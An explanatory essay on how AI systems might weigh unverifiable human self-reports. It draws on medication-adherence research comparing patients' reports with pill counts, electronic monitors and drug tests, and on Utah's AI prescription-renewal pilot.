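# How AI systems should verify human reports they cannot directly observe

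## Reports an AI system has no way to observe

AI assistants answer questions, and increasingly carry out tasks, based on what people tell them. Much of this is *self-report*, a person's statement about their own behaviour, state, identity or circumstances. Self-reports are a kind of *testimony*, which covers any statement that one party offers to another as true. A system that communicates by text relies on testimony more than most listeners do, because it often has no other evidence. This becomes a problem when the right next step depends on whether the report is true.

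Suppose a woman whose doctor has prescribed three drugs for high blood pressure tells a health assistant that her readings at home are still around 150 over 95 and that she took every dose this week. She asks whether she needs a fourth drug. The answer depends on whether she did take every dose. *Investigation and management of resistant hypertension* (Faconti, George and colleagues, 2024), a position statement from the British and Irish Hypertension Society, says that doctors should call high blood pressure "resistant" only after ruling out, among other things, poor *adherence*, the degree to which a person takes a treatment as agreed with the prescriber. If she took the tablets, she may need tests for an underlying cause, or stronger treatment. If she missed half of them, the first three drugs have not had a fair trial, and adding a fourth is a poor solution. Studies that looked for the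 drugs in blood or urine found poor adherence in around half of people with apparently resistant hypertension. She could also misreport her doses by mistake, because hypertension, as *Chemical adherence testing in the clinical management of hypertension* points out, produces no discernible experience of illness. She would not notice a missed tablet the way she would notice a missed painkiller.

Some products are already in roughly this position. *MedPlanner adds personalised health tools to AskHEMI* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an AI health app whose users can record each dose as taken or skipped. Every entry in the resulting log is a self-report, even though the log looks like measured data.

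Doctronic, an AI service that has handled prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026, has somewhat more information. Its chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). That database records what pharmacies dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a health record from the patient's own doctor may also contain recent blood tests, or a new diagnosis that the patient did not mention. Doctronic's rules pass doubtful cases to a physician, but critics writing in JAMA Internal Medicine argue that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). Human clinicians often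 lack the full record too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that emergency doctors may rely on the patient's spoken account, though they can at least examine the patient in person.

### Five kinds of report

Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, wrote ninety one-line situations in which an assistant must rely on a user's report that it cannot verify. They grouped the situations by whether the assistant must trust the user's competence, good intentions or integrity. Grouping reports by what they are about is more useful for deciding what could be checked.

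**Past behaviour.** Examples include the woman's doses and a case from Lasnier and colleagues in which a user says that the backup completed and asks for a data migration without a trial run. Independent evidence could usually settle such a report. A laboratory can find the drug in urine, and a nurse can watch the patient swallow it. An *agent* (an AI system that takes actions with tools, as well as answering in text) could list the backup files and try to restore them if it had access to the server. The obstacles are access and cost. But some behaviour leaves no trace. If a user says they read a contract from end to end, nobody can establish that afterwards.

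**Inner states** such as pain are different because no instrument measures them directly. The International Association for the Study of Pain revised its definition of pain in 2020. Its notes, reproduced in *Don't tell me, show me*, state that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain and that listeners should respect a person's report of an experience as pain. An older note, quoted in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, said that when people report pain without tissue damage, their subjective report usually cannot distinguish the experience from other pain, and listeners should accept it as pain. A doctor can still test a patient's claim about what caused the experience. For example, some patients say that a blood pressure drug makes them ill, but trials cited in *Renal denervation beyond resistant hypertension* found that many symptoms patients blame on drugs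 also occur on placebo. Those patients may well have described their symptoms accurately but been wrong about the cause.

**Identity and credentials.** A user may say they are an adult, a nurse, or a club treasurer. Documents and professional registers can confirm most such claims. It is harder to link a document to the person typing, because an account in an adult's name is only weak evidence that an adult is using it.

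Some reports describe the state of something only the user can see, such as the blood pressure reading of 150 over 95, a rash or an error message. A photograph, a complete log or a connected device could replace the description, but the user usually still chooses what to photograph or paste. Lasnier and colleagues include a user who pastes a truncated error log and asks for the root cause. Every line in that log may be genuine, but the important one may be missing.

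**Judgements of the AI's own work** range from a thumbs-up to a formal review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the pilot's first five months. Such judgements are partly checkable. Blood tests and later events can help show whether a renewal was safe, but the AI cannot observe whether a patient found the explanation reassuring, because that is an inner state. Reviewers can also miss the same things the AI missed. A physician who reads the same conversation depends on the same patient's account, so if the patient left out a stomach ulcer, the AI and the physician may agree and both be wrong.

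### Error, misunderstanding and deceit

A report can be false because the speaker is mistaken about the facts, because speaker and listener understand the words differently, or because the speaker means to mislead. *Medication nonadherence* (Chapman and Chan, 2025), a review of research on adherence, describes versions of all three. Patients may not remember the doses they missed. They may have misunderstood what the doctor recommended, in which case they can follow the wrong instructions faithfully and sincerely report that they complied. And they may conceal what they did. Hippocrates warned around 400 BC that patients often "lie about the taking of things prescribed".

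Suppose three people each tell an AI assistant that they took every dose of their medication this week. The first forgot Wednesday's dose and does not remember forgetting. The second takes one tablet a day and believes that this is the prescription, but the label says two. The third stopped on Monday because the tablets made her ankles swell, and she does not want a lecture. The assistant receives the same sentence from all three. A doctor seeing them in person might notice hesitation or ask to see the box, but the signs are still weak, and the patients themselves may not know which case they are in. Some reports also fall between error and deceit, as when a patient half remembers missing a dose but says she took them all.

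To estimate how many doses the patient took, the assistant may not need to know why a report is false, because a study that counts how often such reports prove false includes all three causes. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next, since a reminder would help the forgetful patient but not the one with swollen ankles. It also affects how well the study's count applies when people report to a different listener. People probably forget at similar rates whoever is asking, but a person who wants something from the system can learn which claims get it. The Utah pilot shows the gap between typical and adversarial users. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when users behaved adversarially, but the Office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood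 of harm to typical users.

### Why research on medicine-taking is useful

Finding out how often a kind of report is true requires both the report and an independent measurement from the same people. Operators of AI systems rarely have both, but medical researchers have collected them for decades, because a drug trial is hard to interpret if nobody knows which participants took the drug.

Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao (2025), in *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases*, found 314 studies from 2019 to 2024 that had adherence as their main outcome. Self-report questionnaires were the most common method, used in 225 studies (72%), compared with 69 that used pharmacy records and 19 that used electronic monitors. Only ten studies compared self-reports with objective measures in the same patients, which is the evidence that matters most here. The review left out infectious diseases and children,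 and there is more of this evidence for both. *Adherence to Oral Chemotherapy in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia during Maintenance Therapy* lists fourteen publications that used both kinds of measure, and most of them found lower adherence with objective measures than with self-reports.

It is unclear how far the findings apply to claims about other things, such as a backup or someone's age. People are tempted to misreport taking tablets, or forget to take them, for reasons particular to that behaviour, so the method can be applied to other claims more safely than the numbers can.

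The method depends on a *reference measure*: an independent measurement, itself fallible, against which researchers compare the reports. It would be convenient to call this the truth, but Chapman and Chan find no measure of adherence that deserves the name of gold standard for every purpose. Each method records something near the act of taking the medicine:

- A pill count shows how many tablets have left the bottle, including any that the patient lost or threw away.
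- Pharmacy records show what the patient collected.
- An electronic cap records when the bottle opened, and a patient can open a bottle without swallowing anything.
- A urine or blood test does detect the drug in the body, but people metabolise drugs at different rates.

Reference measures can disagree badly with one another. In one study that Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao tabulate, adherence in the same sample was 97.8% by pharmacy refills and 42.7% by electronic monitor. Measurement can also change the behaviour it records, an effect known as *reactivity*. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cautions that people may take their medicine more reliably when they know researchers are observing them.

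### Four numbers

Four quantities describe how well a report matches a reference measure. An example with 100 patients can illustrate them, assuming for now that the reference measure is perfect.

| | Report taking every dose | Report missing some | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took every dose | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Missed some | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant group before anyone reports anything. Here 50 of 100 patients took every dose, so the base rate of full adherence is 50%.

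*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a report identifies. Of the 50 people who took every dose, 45 say so and five misremember, so sensitivity is 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that a report leaves out. Of the 50 who missed some doses, 20 admit it, so specificity is 40%.

The *positive predictive value* of a report is the share of people making it who are correct. In this group, 75 patients report taking every dose and 45 of them did, so the value is 60%. The assistant in the opening example needs this number because it has to infer from a patient's report whether the patient took every dose.

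The predictive value is not a fixed property of the question or of people's honesty, since it moves with the base rate. Keep sensitivity and specificity as they are, but suppose that 90 of the 100 patients took every dose. Then 81 of them say so, joined by 6 of the 10 who did not, and the predictive value rises to 93%. If only 20 took every dose, it falls to 27%. (The *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a report is if true and if false, stays the same throughout.)

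Some published figures on medication adherence are sensitivities and specificities, while others are predictive values, and the two are easy to confuse. Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao give a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 64% for a common questionnaire, the Medication Adherence Report Scale, compared with objective measures. Chapman and Chan cite a US study of people taking medicine to prevent HIV, in which urine tests indicated missed doses in 12–15% of those who reported full adherence. If we accept the urine test as the reference, reports of full adherence had a predictive value of 85–88% in that group. Applying that figure to patients with stubborn high blood pressure would be a mistake, because poor adherence is probably more common among them.

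### Credulity and unwarranted suspicion

An assistant can give reports more weight than their record supports, which is *credulity*, or less, which is *unwarranted suspicion*. Among the 75 imaginary patients who report taking every dose, an assistant that believes all of them will be wrong about 30, and one that believes none of them will be wrong about 45. Counting mistakes does not settle which policy is better, because the two kinds of mistake do different harm. Credulity may lead to a fourth drug for someone who is not taking the first three, or to a migration that destroys the only copy of the data. Unwarranted suspicion sends a patient with truly resistant hypertension home with advice to take the tablets she is already taking, and leaves someone in pain without help. Lasnier and colleagues make the same point about agents, which can do harm by acting on false information and can block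 legitimate requests by rejecting users' information indiscriminately.

Utah's regulators had to decide how far an AI system that renews prescriptions should rely on what patients report. For renewals of certain blood thinners, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that the system first ask about bleeding, unusual bruising and recent procedures, and send the request to a physician if the patient answers "yes" to any question. A patient who wrongly answers "no" would pass this screen, which is one reason the Office also wanted current laboratory results on file for these drugs. For the pilot as a whole, it considered letting the AI renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's health record or arranging a telehealth appointment. It decided against this, partly because the rule might shut some patients out. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary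 care provider. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note the reasons of those who decline. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had already asked in March for the program to stop, because automatic renewals might miss side effects and drug interactions.

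## How patients' reports of taking medicine compare with measurements

Studies that compare patients' reports of taking their medicine with independent measurements reach very different results. In one group the measurements supported about 86% of the reports, and in another only about a third. Some of this spread comes from differences between the patients, and some from what the researchers chose to measure.

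### What each method records

A questionnaire records what a patient remembers and is willing to say. The Medication Adherence Report Scale has five statements, such as "I forget to take my diabetes medicines", which the patient marks from 1 (always true) to 5 (never true). The marks add up to a score between 5 and 25, where 25 means the patient reported no lapses. In *Does Electronic Monitoring Influence Adherence to Medication?* (2014), Sutton, Kinmonth and colleagues gave the scale to people with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar was too high. The average score was 23.6, so close to the maximum that the scores do little to distinguish one patient from another. Other researchers ask patients on how many of the past seven days they took their medicine, or ask them to mark their adherence on a line from 0 to 100%.

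*Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence* (Agot, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) describes how staff counted pills in FEM-PrEP, an HIV-prevention trial. They gave each woman 30 to 37 pills, and she returned about 28 days later. Staff subtracted the number of pills she brought back from the number they had given her, then compared the result with the number of days that had passed.

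A chip in an electronic cap stores the date and time of every opening. Researchers download the record and treat each opening as one dose. They can then see patterns that a monthly count would miss, such as skipped weekends or doses taken six hours late. Chapman and Chan mention that some inhalers can register the inhalation itself.

A drug test measures how much of a drug is in blood, urine or some other sample, and researchers compare the amount with a cut-off. The period a test covers depends on how quickly the drug disappears. Tenofovir, the drug in most of the studies below, has a half-life of about nine hours in plasma (the liquid part of blood). Only about 2.5% is left after two days, so a fairly high plasma level means the person took a pill in the last day or two. Inside blood cells, the body turns tenofovir into a form with a half-life of more than 72 hours. At least a fifth of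 this form remains after a week, and it builds up with regular use. To check a claim about the past month, researchers also need the measurement from the cells.

### Two HIV-prevention trials

The most discouraging results come from trials of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), in which people without HIV take antiviral drugs to avoid catching it. The VOICE trial tested two kinds of tablet and a vaginal gel, all containing tenofovir, in 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The women were supposed to use their product every day. None of the products reduced infections, which raised the question of whether the women had used them.

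Van der Straten, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures*, studied a random subsample of women whom the trial had assigned to a real drug rather than a placebo. They had both drug levels and behavioural data for 472 women, 314 in the tablet group and 158 in the gel group, and picked one quarterly visit at random for each. The three behavioural measures were each woman's answer in a face-to-face interview about how often she had used the product in the past seven days, her answer to the same question in private on a computer, and pharmacists' monthly counts of unused tablets or gel applicators.

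The researchers counted a woman as non-adherent only if the drug level in her sample was as low as they would expect after a week without use. Even so, 69% of the tablet group and 65% of the gel group were non-adherent. In face-to-face interviews, only 4% of the tablet group and 2% of the gel group reported taking no doses in the past week. When women answered by computer, 6% of each group did. Product counts suggested low use in 8% of the tablet group and 6% of the gel group.

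The face-to-face answers of the 306 women in the tablet group who had complete data look like this:

| | Reported at least one dose in the past week | Reported no dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug level showed some use | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Drug level showed no use | 197 | 11 | 208 |
| Total | 295 | 11 | 306 |

With the drug level as the reference, the sensitivity of a report of use was 100%, because every woman who had taken a tablet said so. The specificity was about 5%, because only 11 of the 208 women who had taken none admitted it. A listener who knew the base rate would put the chance that a woman had taken a tablet that week at 32% before hearing her report, and should raise it to 33% after hearing that she had.

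Few women reported not using the product, but those reports were nearly always true. Drug levels matched the reports of all 11 women who told the interviewer they had taken nothing and all 19 who told the computer. In the gel group, 12 of 13 such reports were correct across the two kinds of interview.

Each behavioural measure agreed with the drug levels for only 36% to 43% of the women. Van der Straten and colleagues then built statistical models that combined all three measures to see whether they could identify the women who were not using the product. They scored the models by the "area under the curve", which is the probability that a model, given one user and one non-user, correctly identifies which is which. The combined models scored 0.63 for tablets and 0.59 for gel, where random guessing would score 0.5. Background information also did little to identify the women who over-reported.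 In the tablet group, unmarried women and women who were very worried about HIV over-reported somewhat more often, but neither pattern appeared in the gel group. Age, education and sexual behaviour did not predict over-reporting in either group.

FEM-PrEP tested a daily tenofovir-based tablet in 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania, and it also failed to show protection. Agot and colleagues examined samples from nearly 1,200 visits by 150 randomly chosen women assigned to the drug. They matched each claim about taking the tablets to the drug level expected if it were true, and calculated the claim's positive predictive value.

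| Report or pill count | Drug level needed to support it | Visits where the level supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Took a pill on at least 6 of the last 7 days | Plasma level expected after a pill in the last day or two | 420 of 1,105 (38.0%) |
| Took at least one pill in the last 7 days | A trace in plasma | 490 of 1,162 (42.2%) |
| "Usually" or "always" took the pills in the last 4 weeks | The higher plasma level, plus a level in blood cells expected from steady use | 329 of 1,146 (28.7%) |
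| Pill count consistent with missing no more than one day in 4 weeks | The same two levels | 249 of 952 (26.2%) |

Reports of taking at least one pill were the most reliable, but more than half were still wrong. Pill counts were the least reliable, although they seem more objective than self-reports. Agot and colleagues chose cut-offs that an adherent woman would be fairly sure to reach, so these values are more likely to be too high than too low.

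The predictive values also fell during the trial, from 27–56% at week 4 to 23–30% at week 52. Agot and colleagues point out that the women may have taken fewer pills while continuing to give the same answers, rather than becoming less honest. When nearly everyone reports good adherence, the predictive value stays close to the proportion who actually adhere and falls as that proportion falls.

Agot and colleagues list other trials with similar discrepancies. In one trial of a drug to suppress genital herpes, adherence was 90% by pill count, but only 55% of participants had the drug in their urine.

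### Where reports did better

The figure of 12–15% that Chapman and Chan cite for failed urine tests looks much more encouraging. It comes from *Discrepancies Between Self-Reported Adherence and a Biomarker of Adherence in Real-World Settings* (Hebel, Kahn-Woods and colleagues, 2020), which collected results from two clinics that prescribe PrEP, one in Florida and one in Texas. At each quarterly visit, a clinician asked about recent pill-taking. The clinicians typically classed patients as adherent unless they mentioned missing more than one dose in the past week or having trouble with the tablets. The clinics then sent these patients' urine to a laboratory, where 564 of 3,987 tests (14.1%) showed that the patient had taken no dose for at least 48 hours. The share was 14.5% in Florida and 12.6% in Texas.

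Chapman and Chan describe this as a share of patients who reported full adherence, which is a little off. The figure counts tests, and the 3,987 tests came from 1,520 patients, so a small number of people could account for many of the failures. The patients had not necessarily claimed full adherence. Someone who took a tablet every other day could also pass a 48-hour test. (Three of the nine authors worked for the company behind the test, which had an interest in showing that self-report misses people.)

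Still, the contrast with VOICE is large, even though the clinics' test was harder to pass than VOICE's, which looked for any use within a week. But the clinics' patients did not necessarily give more informative answers. If 86% of all patients had taken a recent dose and every patient said yes, 86% of the answers would be correct, yet they would carry no information about who had taken a dose. To rule this out, the clinics would also have had to test the patients who admitted missing doses, and they did not.

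For medicines more generally, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Correlation between adherence rates measured by MEMS and self-reported questionnaires*, pooled studies that compared questionnaires with electronic caps (MEMS is a common brand). They found 138 studies that used both, but could get a correlation from only 11, which had 1,684 patients in total. The pooled correlation was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.56), and correlations in individual studies ranged from 0.24 to 0.87. Average adherence was 84.0% by questionnaire and 74.9% by cap.

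Shi and colleagues, whose work the drug company Eli Lilly funded, seem too generous in concluding that questionnaires provide a good estimate of adherence. A correlation of 0.45 means that differences in patients' reports account for about a fifth of the differences in what the caps record (0.45 squared is 0.20). The correlation also doesn't show how much patients exaggerate, since it would be a perfect 1 even if every patient added exactly 20 points to the true figure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured association and not agreement.

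In *The Validity and Reliability of Self-Reported Adherence to Using Offloading Treatment*, Ababneh, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) made the same kind of comparison for a medical boot instead of a medicine. They studied 53 people in Jordan with diabetic foot ulcers who had to wear a removable knee-high boot whenever they walked, to keep pressure off the wound. Patients estimated the percentage of their daily steps that they took in the boot. For the next week they had one activity monitor on the boot and another on the wrist, and the researchers did not tell them what the monitors were for. A 15-minute period of activity counted as adherent if the boot monitor recorded at least half as many steps as the wrist monitor.

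The median patient reported 90%, and the median measurement was 35%. The correlation was 0.46, almost the same as in Shi and colleagues, but the average gap was 43 percentage points, compared with 9 in theirs. The gap also varied widely between patients, with 95% of them expected to fall between about −4 and +90 points. Subtracting 43 from everyone's answer would correct the average but still leave many individual estimates badly wrong. Part of the gap may come from a misunderstanding, since some patients think walking at home does not count.

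Patients' reports agreed best with measurements among people with a transplanted kidney, who risk losing it if they skip the drugs that prevent rejection. In *Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation*, Lieb, Hepp and colleagues (2020) gave 78 patients an electronic pillbox for three months and phoned them every two weeks to ask about missed and late doses. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the calls and the pillbox was 0.74 for missed doses and 0.88 for doses that patients missed or took more than half an hour early or late.

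At the start, each patient and their doctor rated the patient's adherence. The patient's rating predicted what the pillbox later recorded, but the doctor's rating and the variation in drug levels in the blood did not. The doctors rated 5 patients as less than adherent, including only 3 of the 22 who admitted some lapse on a questionnaire.

This result calls for caution. The patients took about 99% of their doses, knew that the pillbox was recording them, and had volunteered for a study that many others declined. The researchers also used the patients' diaries to correct the pillbox data, so the two sources were not fully independent. The patients still reported only about a third of their missed doses, an average of 0.26 each over the three months, compared with the 0.83 that the pillbox recorded. Patients who missed more doses did tend to report more.

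That pattern fits a suggestion by Langebeek, Gisolf and colleagues (2014) that self-reports overstate everyone's adherence but leave patients in much the same order. Their paper, *Predictors and correlates of adherence to combination antiretroviral therapy (ART)*, pooled 207 studies of people taking medicine for HIV to find which factors, such as depression or trust in the doctor, are associated with adherence. Because self-reports contain more error, they expected weaker associations in studies that relied on them than in studies that used electronic monitors. With a couple of exceptions, they found little difference, which their suggestion might explain.

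If this is right, an assistant could use reports to judge which of two patients is more likely to be missing doses, even if it could not trust either figure. But Langebeek and colleagues did not test this by ranking the same patients by both report and measurement. Only 23 of their 216 samples used electronic monitors, so they could have overlooked real differences. When Sutton and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with cap data in 81 of their diabetes patients, the correlation was only 0.27, a fairly weak match in rank. Reports also cannot be used to rank patients who all give the same answer. In FEM-PrEP, the women reported taking at least one pill in the past week at 99.6% of visits, so their answers gave almost no basis for ranking them.

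### How the reference measures fail

So far the measurements have served as the standard, but each of them goes wrong in its own way.

A pill count is the easiest measure to falsify, because a patient can throw tablets away before the appointment. In FEM-PrEP, pill counts suggested near-perfect use in 82% of the four-week intervals, but drug levels supported only about a quarter of those, so many of the missing pills had evidently not been taken. Agot and colleagues therefore classed pill counts with self-reports, as measures that depend on the participant.

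Electronic caps that log bottle openings are harder to fool systematically, but ordinary behavior can make their records wrong. A patient who takes out three tablets before a weekend away appears to miss two doses, and one who opens the bottle to show it to a visitor appears to take an extra one. Denhaerynck, Schäfer-Keller and colleagues (2008), in *Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy*, asked 250 kidney-transplant patients in Switzerland to write down every mismatch between openings and doses for three months. Of these patients, 62% noted at least one, and the researchers made 1,084 corrections to a record of 44,761 events. More than a quarter of the corrections were for tablets that patients had taken out early and swallowed later.

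The larger problem was that 23 patients did not use the bottle as instructed for stretches averaging about two weeks. Some, for example, left it at home during a holiday and took their medicine from another supply. When the researchers removed those days, the average share of correctly dosed days rose from 92.9% to 96.3%, which means that nearly half of the apparent dosing lapses were failures to use the bottle as instructed.

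One patient insisted that he had taken his medicine better than the record from his bottle cap indicated. A researcher unscrewed the cap repeatedly for a week, and it recorded nothing. It had gradually stopped working during the study. The fault affected one cap in 250, but without the patient's objection the researchers might have trusted its record.

These corrections are somewhat circular, because Denhaerynck and colleagues could find most mismatches only by relying on what patients told them. A patient who opened the bottle each morning but threw the tablet away would probably not have noted it. The corrections therefore mainly fix errors that make patients look less adherent than they are, and leave in place errors that make them look more adherent.

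Drug tests avoid most of this, because a person can't pass one without some drug in the body. But someone who has ignored the tablets for weeks can pass a plasma or urine test by taking one on the morning of the appointment, which researchers call white-coat adherence. Agot and colleagues and Hebel and colleagues both warn that they would have counted such people as truthful, so misreporting was probably more common than they reported. Differences in metabolism or another medicine can also produce a low level in someone who missed no doses. This matters less when researchers only want to know whether someone took any of the drug, as in VOICE, than when they try to infer from the exact level how regularly someone takes it.

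With all of these methods, patients who know they are being monitored may change how they take their medicine, an effect called reactivity. A measurement can therefore be accurate for the month of monitoring but misleading about the rest of the year. Sutton and colleagues tested for this effect in a randomised trial with 226 adults with type 2 diabetes at 13 English clinics. Half received their main diabetes drug in an electronic container and half in ordinary packaging. After eight weeks, the researchers compared the groups on the adherence questionnaire and on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent weeks.

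The group with electronic containers did slightly better on both measures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Their questionnaire score was 0.4 points higher on a 5-to-25 scale (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.8), and their HbA1c was 0.09 percentage points lower (−0.25 to 0.07). Sutton and colleagues conclude that monitoring may increase adherence a little and that its advantages outweigh this effect.

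The trial is less decisive than it looks because one group had no caps, so the researchers had to compare adherence by self-report. Patients who knew a device was recording them may have answered more candidly, which would lower their scores and hide a real improvement. The blood test does not have this problem, but eight weeks may be too short for it to show a change.

Other evidence suggests that electronic monitoring has some effect on adherence. Sutton and colleagues describe an older randomised trial of psychiatric outpatients taking lithium, in which patients with electronic blister packs collected 82% of their refills, compared with 69% for those with standard packs, although three other measures of adherence showed no clear difference. Denhaerynck and colleagues found that the odds of a missed dose rose by about 30% a month, mostly in the first five weeks, as if the patients were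 gradually forgetting about the cap. Leaving out the first 35 days made little difference to their estimate of the share of correctly dosed days, which fell from 96.7% to 96.3%.

Denhaerynck and colleagues summarise a study of 69 people whose hypertension had resisted treatment, the closest case to the woman who asked about a fourth blood pressure drug. After one to two months with electronic monitoring, their average blood pressure had fallen from about 160/100 to about 140/90. The study had no control group, and people who enter a study when their blood pressure is high tend to have lower readings later anyway. But a drop of that size makes it plausible that some of them had not been taking their tablets and started when a device was recording them.

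### The same claim in different settings

These measurement faults are too small to explain the gap between the best and worst results. In the iPrEx trial of PrEP, reports were more reliable at some sites than at others. *Study product adherence measurement* compared reports with drug levels in 510 participants at their week-24 visit. Self-reports and pharmacy records suggested adherence above 90% overall, but the positive predictive values ranged from 34% to 62% depending on the site. According to *Self-reported Recent PrEP Dosing and Drug Detection*, an analysis of a later open-label study (in which everyone knows they are receiving the real drug), reports in the original trial matched drug levels fairly well only at the American sites.

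The amount of overstatement also varied between trials. Van der Straten and colleagues note that self-report overstated adherence by 14 to 16% in two other African PrEP trials, TDF2 and Partners PrEP, but by more than 50% in VOICE and FEM-PrEP. Most participants in TDF2 and Partners PrEP took the drug, so there was less non-use to conceal. The consequences of an honest answer may also matter. Women in VOICE valued the health care that came with the trial and probably hid their non-use to stay enrolled, whereas a patient at the Florida clinic who admitted to missing doses received extra support.

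*Pharmacologic Drug Detection and Self-Reported Adherence* suggests, based on open-label projects, that the gap may have narrowed for some populations since those trials, but the newer results are uneven. Mustanski (2023) found that 87% of participants reported at least four doses in the past week, while urine and dried-blood tests supported a figure of 67% to 69%. Once the urine result was known, the self-report did not significantly improve the prediction of longer-term adherence. *Correlates of self-reported and biomarker based adherence* found that only 66 of the 219 men studied in an open-label project in Nigeria ever had a protective level of the drug in their blood. An assistant that applied the 86% from Florida and Texas to those men could be very wrong.

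Even within a single group of patients, reports of different kinds of deviation may need different corrections. In the kidney-transplant study, the pillbox recorded about 3.2 times as many missed doses as the patients reported. The ratio was 2.3 when the count also included doses taken more than two hours off schedule, and about 1.5 when it included those taken more than half an hour off. Lieb and colleagues suspect that people admit small deviations more readily than large ones.

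The most relevant figures for the woman with high blood pressure come from two studies in the meta-analysis by Shi and colleagues. In one, 107 people with hypertension reported 81% adherence and their caps recorded 58%. In the other, 66 people with hypertension, diabetes or abnormal blood fats reported 91% and their caps recorded 79%. Reports exceeded recordings by 23 points in the first study and 12 in the second, so no single discount would suit both groups. The correlations between reported and recorded adherence were 0.26 and 0.29, so even with the right discount for her group, an assistant would have little idea how many tablets she had taken.

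## Why people misreport and how the question changes the answer

A patient may misreport a missed dose for several reasons. She may misunderstand what counts as a dose, fail to notice that she missed one, forget it by the time someone asks, make a mistake when fitting her memory to the kind of answer the question calls for, or decide not to mention it. Any of these can produce the same false report, but a better question can prevent only some of them.

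### From the missed dose to the answer

In *Cognitive and Field Testing of a New Set of Medication Adherence Self-Report* (2013), Wilson, Fowler and colleagues gave draft questions to 66 people with HIV in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, then reviewed the answers to find out how each person had arrived at them.

Respondents struggled to say whether they had taken a drug "exactly as the doctor prescribed" because the prescriber was sometimes not a doctor, some doctors had explained very little, and patients often could not remember the details of what they were told. Most could not list their medicines from memory. "The last week" meant the past seven days to some people and a calendar week to others.

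Product names also cause confusion. Walton, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Formative research in Ethiopia and Bangladesh*, tested survey questions about the supplements women take during pregnancy. Women generally understood the English word "iron" to cover any supplement containing iron, and they recognised no term for a multivitamin. A woman could therefore answer a question about iron tablets sincerely, and the survey could still record the wrong product.

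Noticing is hard to study, because people cannot report what they failed to notice. Someone who forgets to take a tablet at breakfast usually doesn't notice at the time, so they have no memory of missing it. Taking a tablet is also so routine that people can easily mistake a memory of taking Tuesday's for a memory of taking Wednesday's.

When people try to remember, they mostly estimate. Wilson and colleagues found that respondents paid little attention to the exact period and described how things generally went. Precise recall was poor over seven days and worse over thirty. Questions about percentages also required arithmetic, which many people got wrong and some skipped by guessing.

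In Ethiopia, women told Walton and colleagues that they calculated how many pills they had taken from the number of months their instructions covered. Such an answer is sincere, but it describes the instructions and contains almost no information about missed doses. Some women who answered "daily" had skipped doses. Walton and colleagues also cite a study in Nepal in which women accurately reported, six months after giving birth, whether they had received iron and folic acid tablets, but considerably overstated how many they had taken.

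The last step is deciding what to say. *Social desirability bias* is the tendency to report what the listener will approve of. *Self-report measures of medication adherence behavior* (Stirratt, Dunbar-Jacob and colleagues, 2015), a review by a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, describes a Dutch study that measured this tendency in people with HIV. Reported adherence was significantly related to the amount of virus in patients' blood only among those with little concern for approval. This doesn't prove that the two groups differ, but it is what we would expect if patients more concerned with approval gave less accurate answers.

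### What trial participants said afterwards

In two HIV-prevention trials, FEM-PrEP and VOICE, drug levels contradicted most reports of use, and researchers later asked former participants why. For *The science of being a study participant* (2015), Corneli, McKenna and colleagues interviewed 88 women from FEM-PrEP and had 224 answer questions on a computer. Of the 224, 70 (31%) said they had overstated their pill-taking. The most common reason, which 48 of them gave, was that they believed admitting missed pills would end their time in the trial. The next most common reasons, according to POZ, a magazine about HIV, were that it was easier to say they had taken the pills and that the staff would be disappointed. Seventy-eight women said they had thrown pills away.

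Agot and colleagues report that only 3 of 63 HIV-negative women (5%) admitted misreporting in interviews during the trial. In exit interviews, after the announcement that the trial would stop early, 10 of 54 (19%) did. Together with the later 31%, these figures suggest that the women became more candid as they had less to lose, but the groups and interview methods differed, so the trend could have other causes. Even 31% is probably much too low, given the drug levels. The reasons women gave for misreporting are also self-reports, and women who never admitted it may have had different reasons.

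In *VOICE-D*, a follow-up study of 171 former VOICE participants, women gave similar accounts. *Misreporting of Product Adherence in the MTN-003/VOICE Trial for HIV Prevention* lists reasons that include wanting to make a good impression on staff, fearing dismissal from the trial, wanting to avoid extra counselling sessions, and finding it easy to get away with misreporting. Some women distrusted the staff and suspected that they were also being dishonest about the products.

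Katz, Mensch and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding women's motivations to participate in MTN-003/VOICE* that women had joined mainly for free health care and regular HIV tests, which some could not have paid for elsewhere. They hid their non-use of the products to avoid being dismissed and losing these benefits, although VOICE did not remove women for non-use. In FEM-PrEP, staff repeatedly told participants that they would not be upset by missed pills, but participants had no way to check this, and many still found it hard to report accurately.

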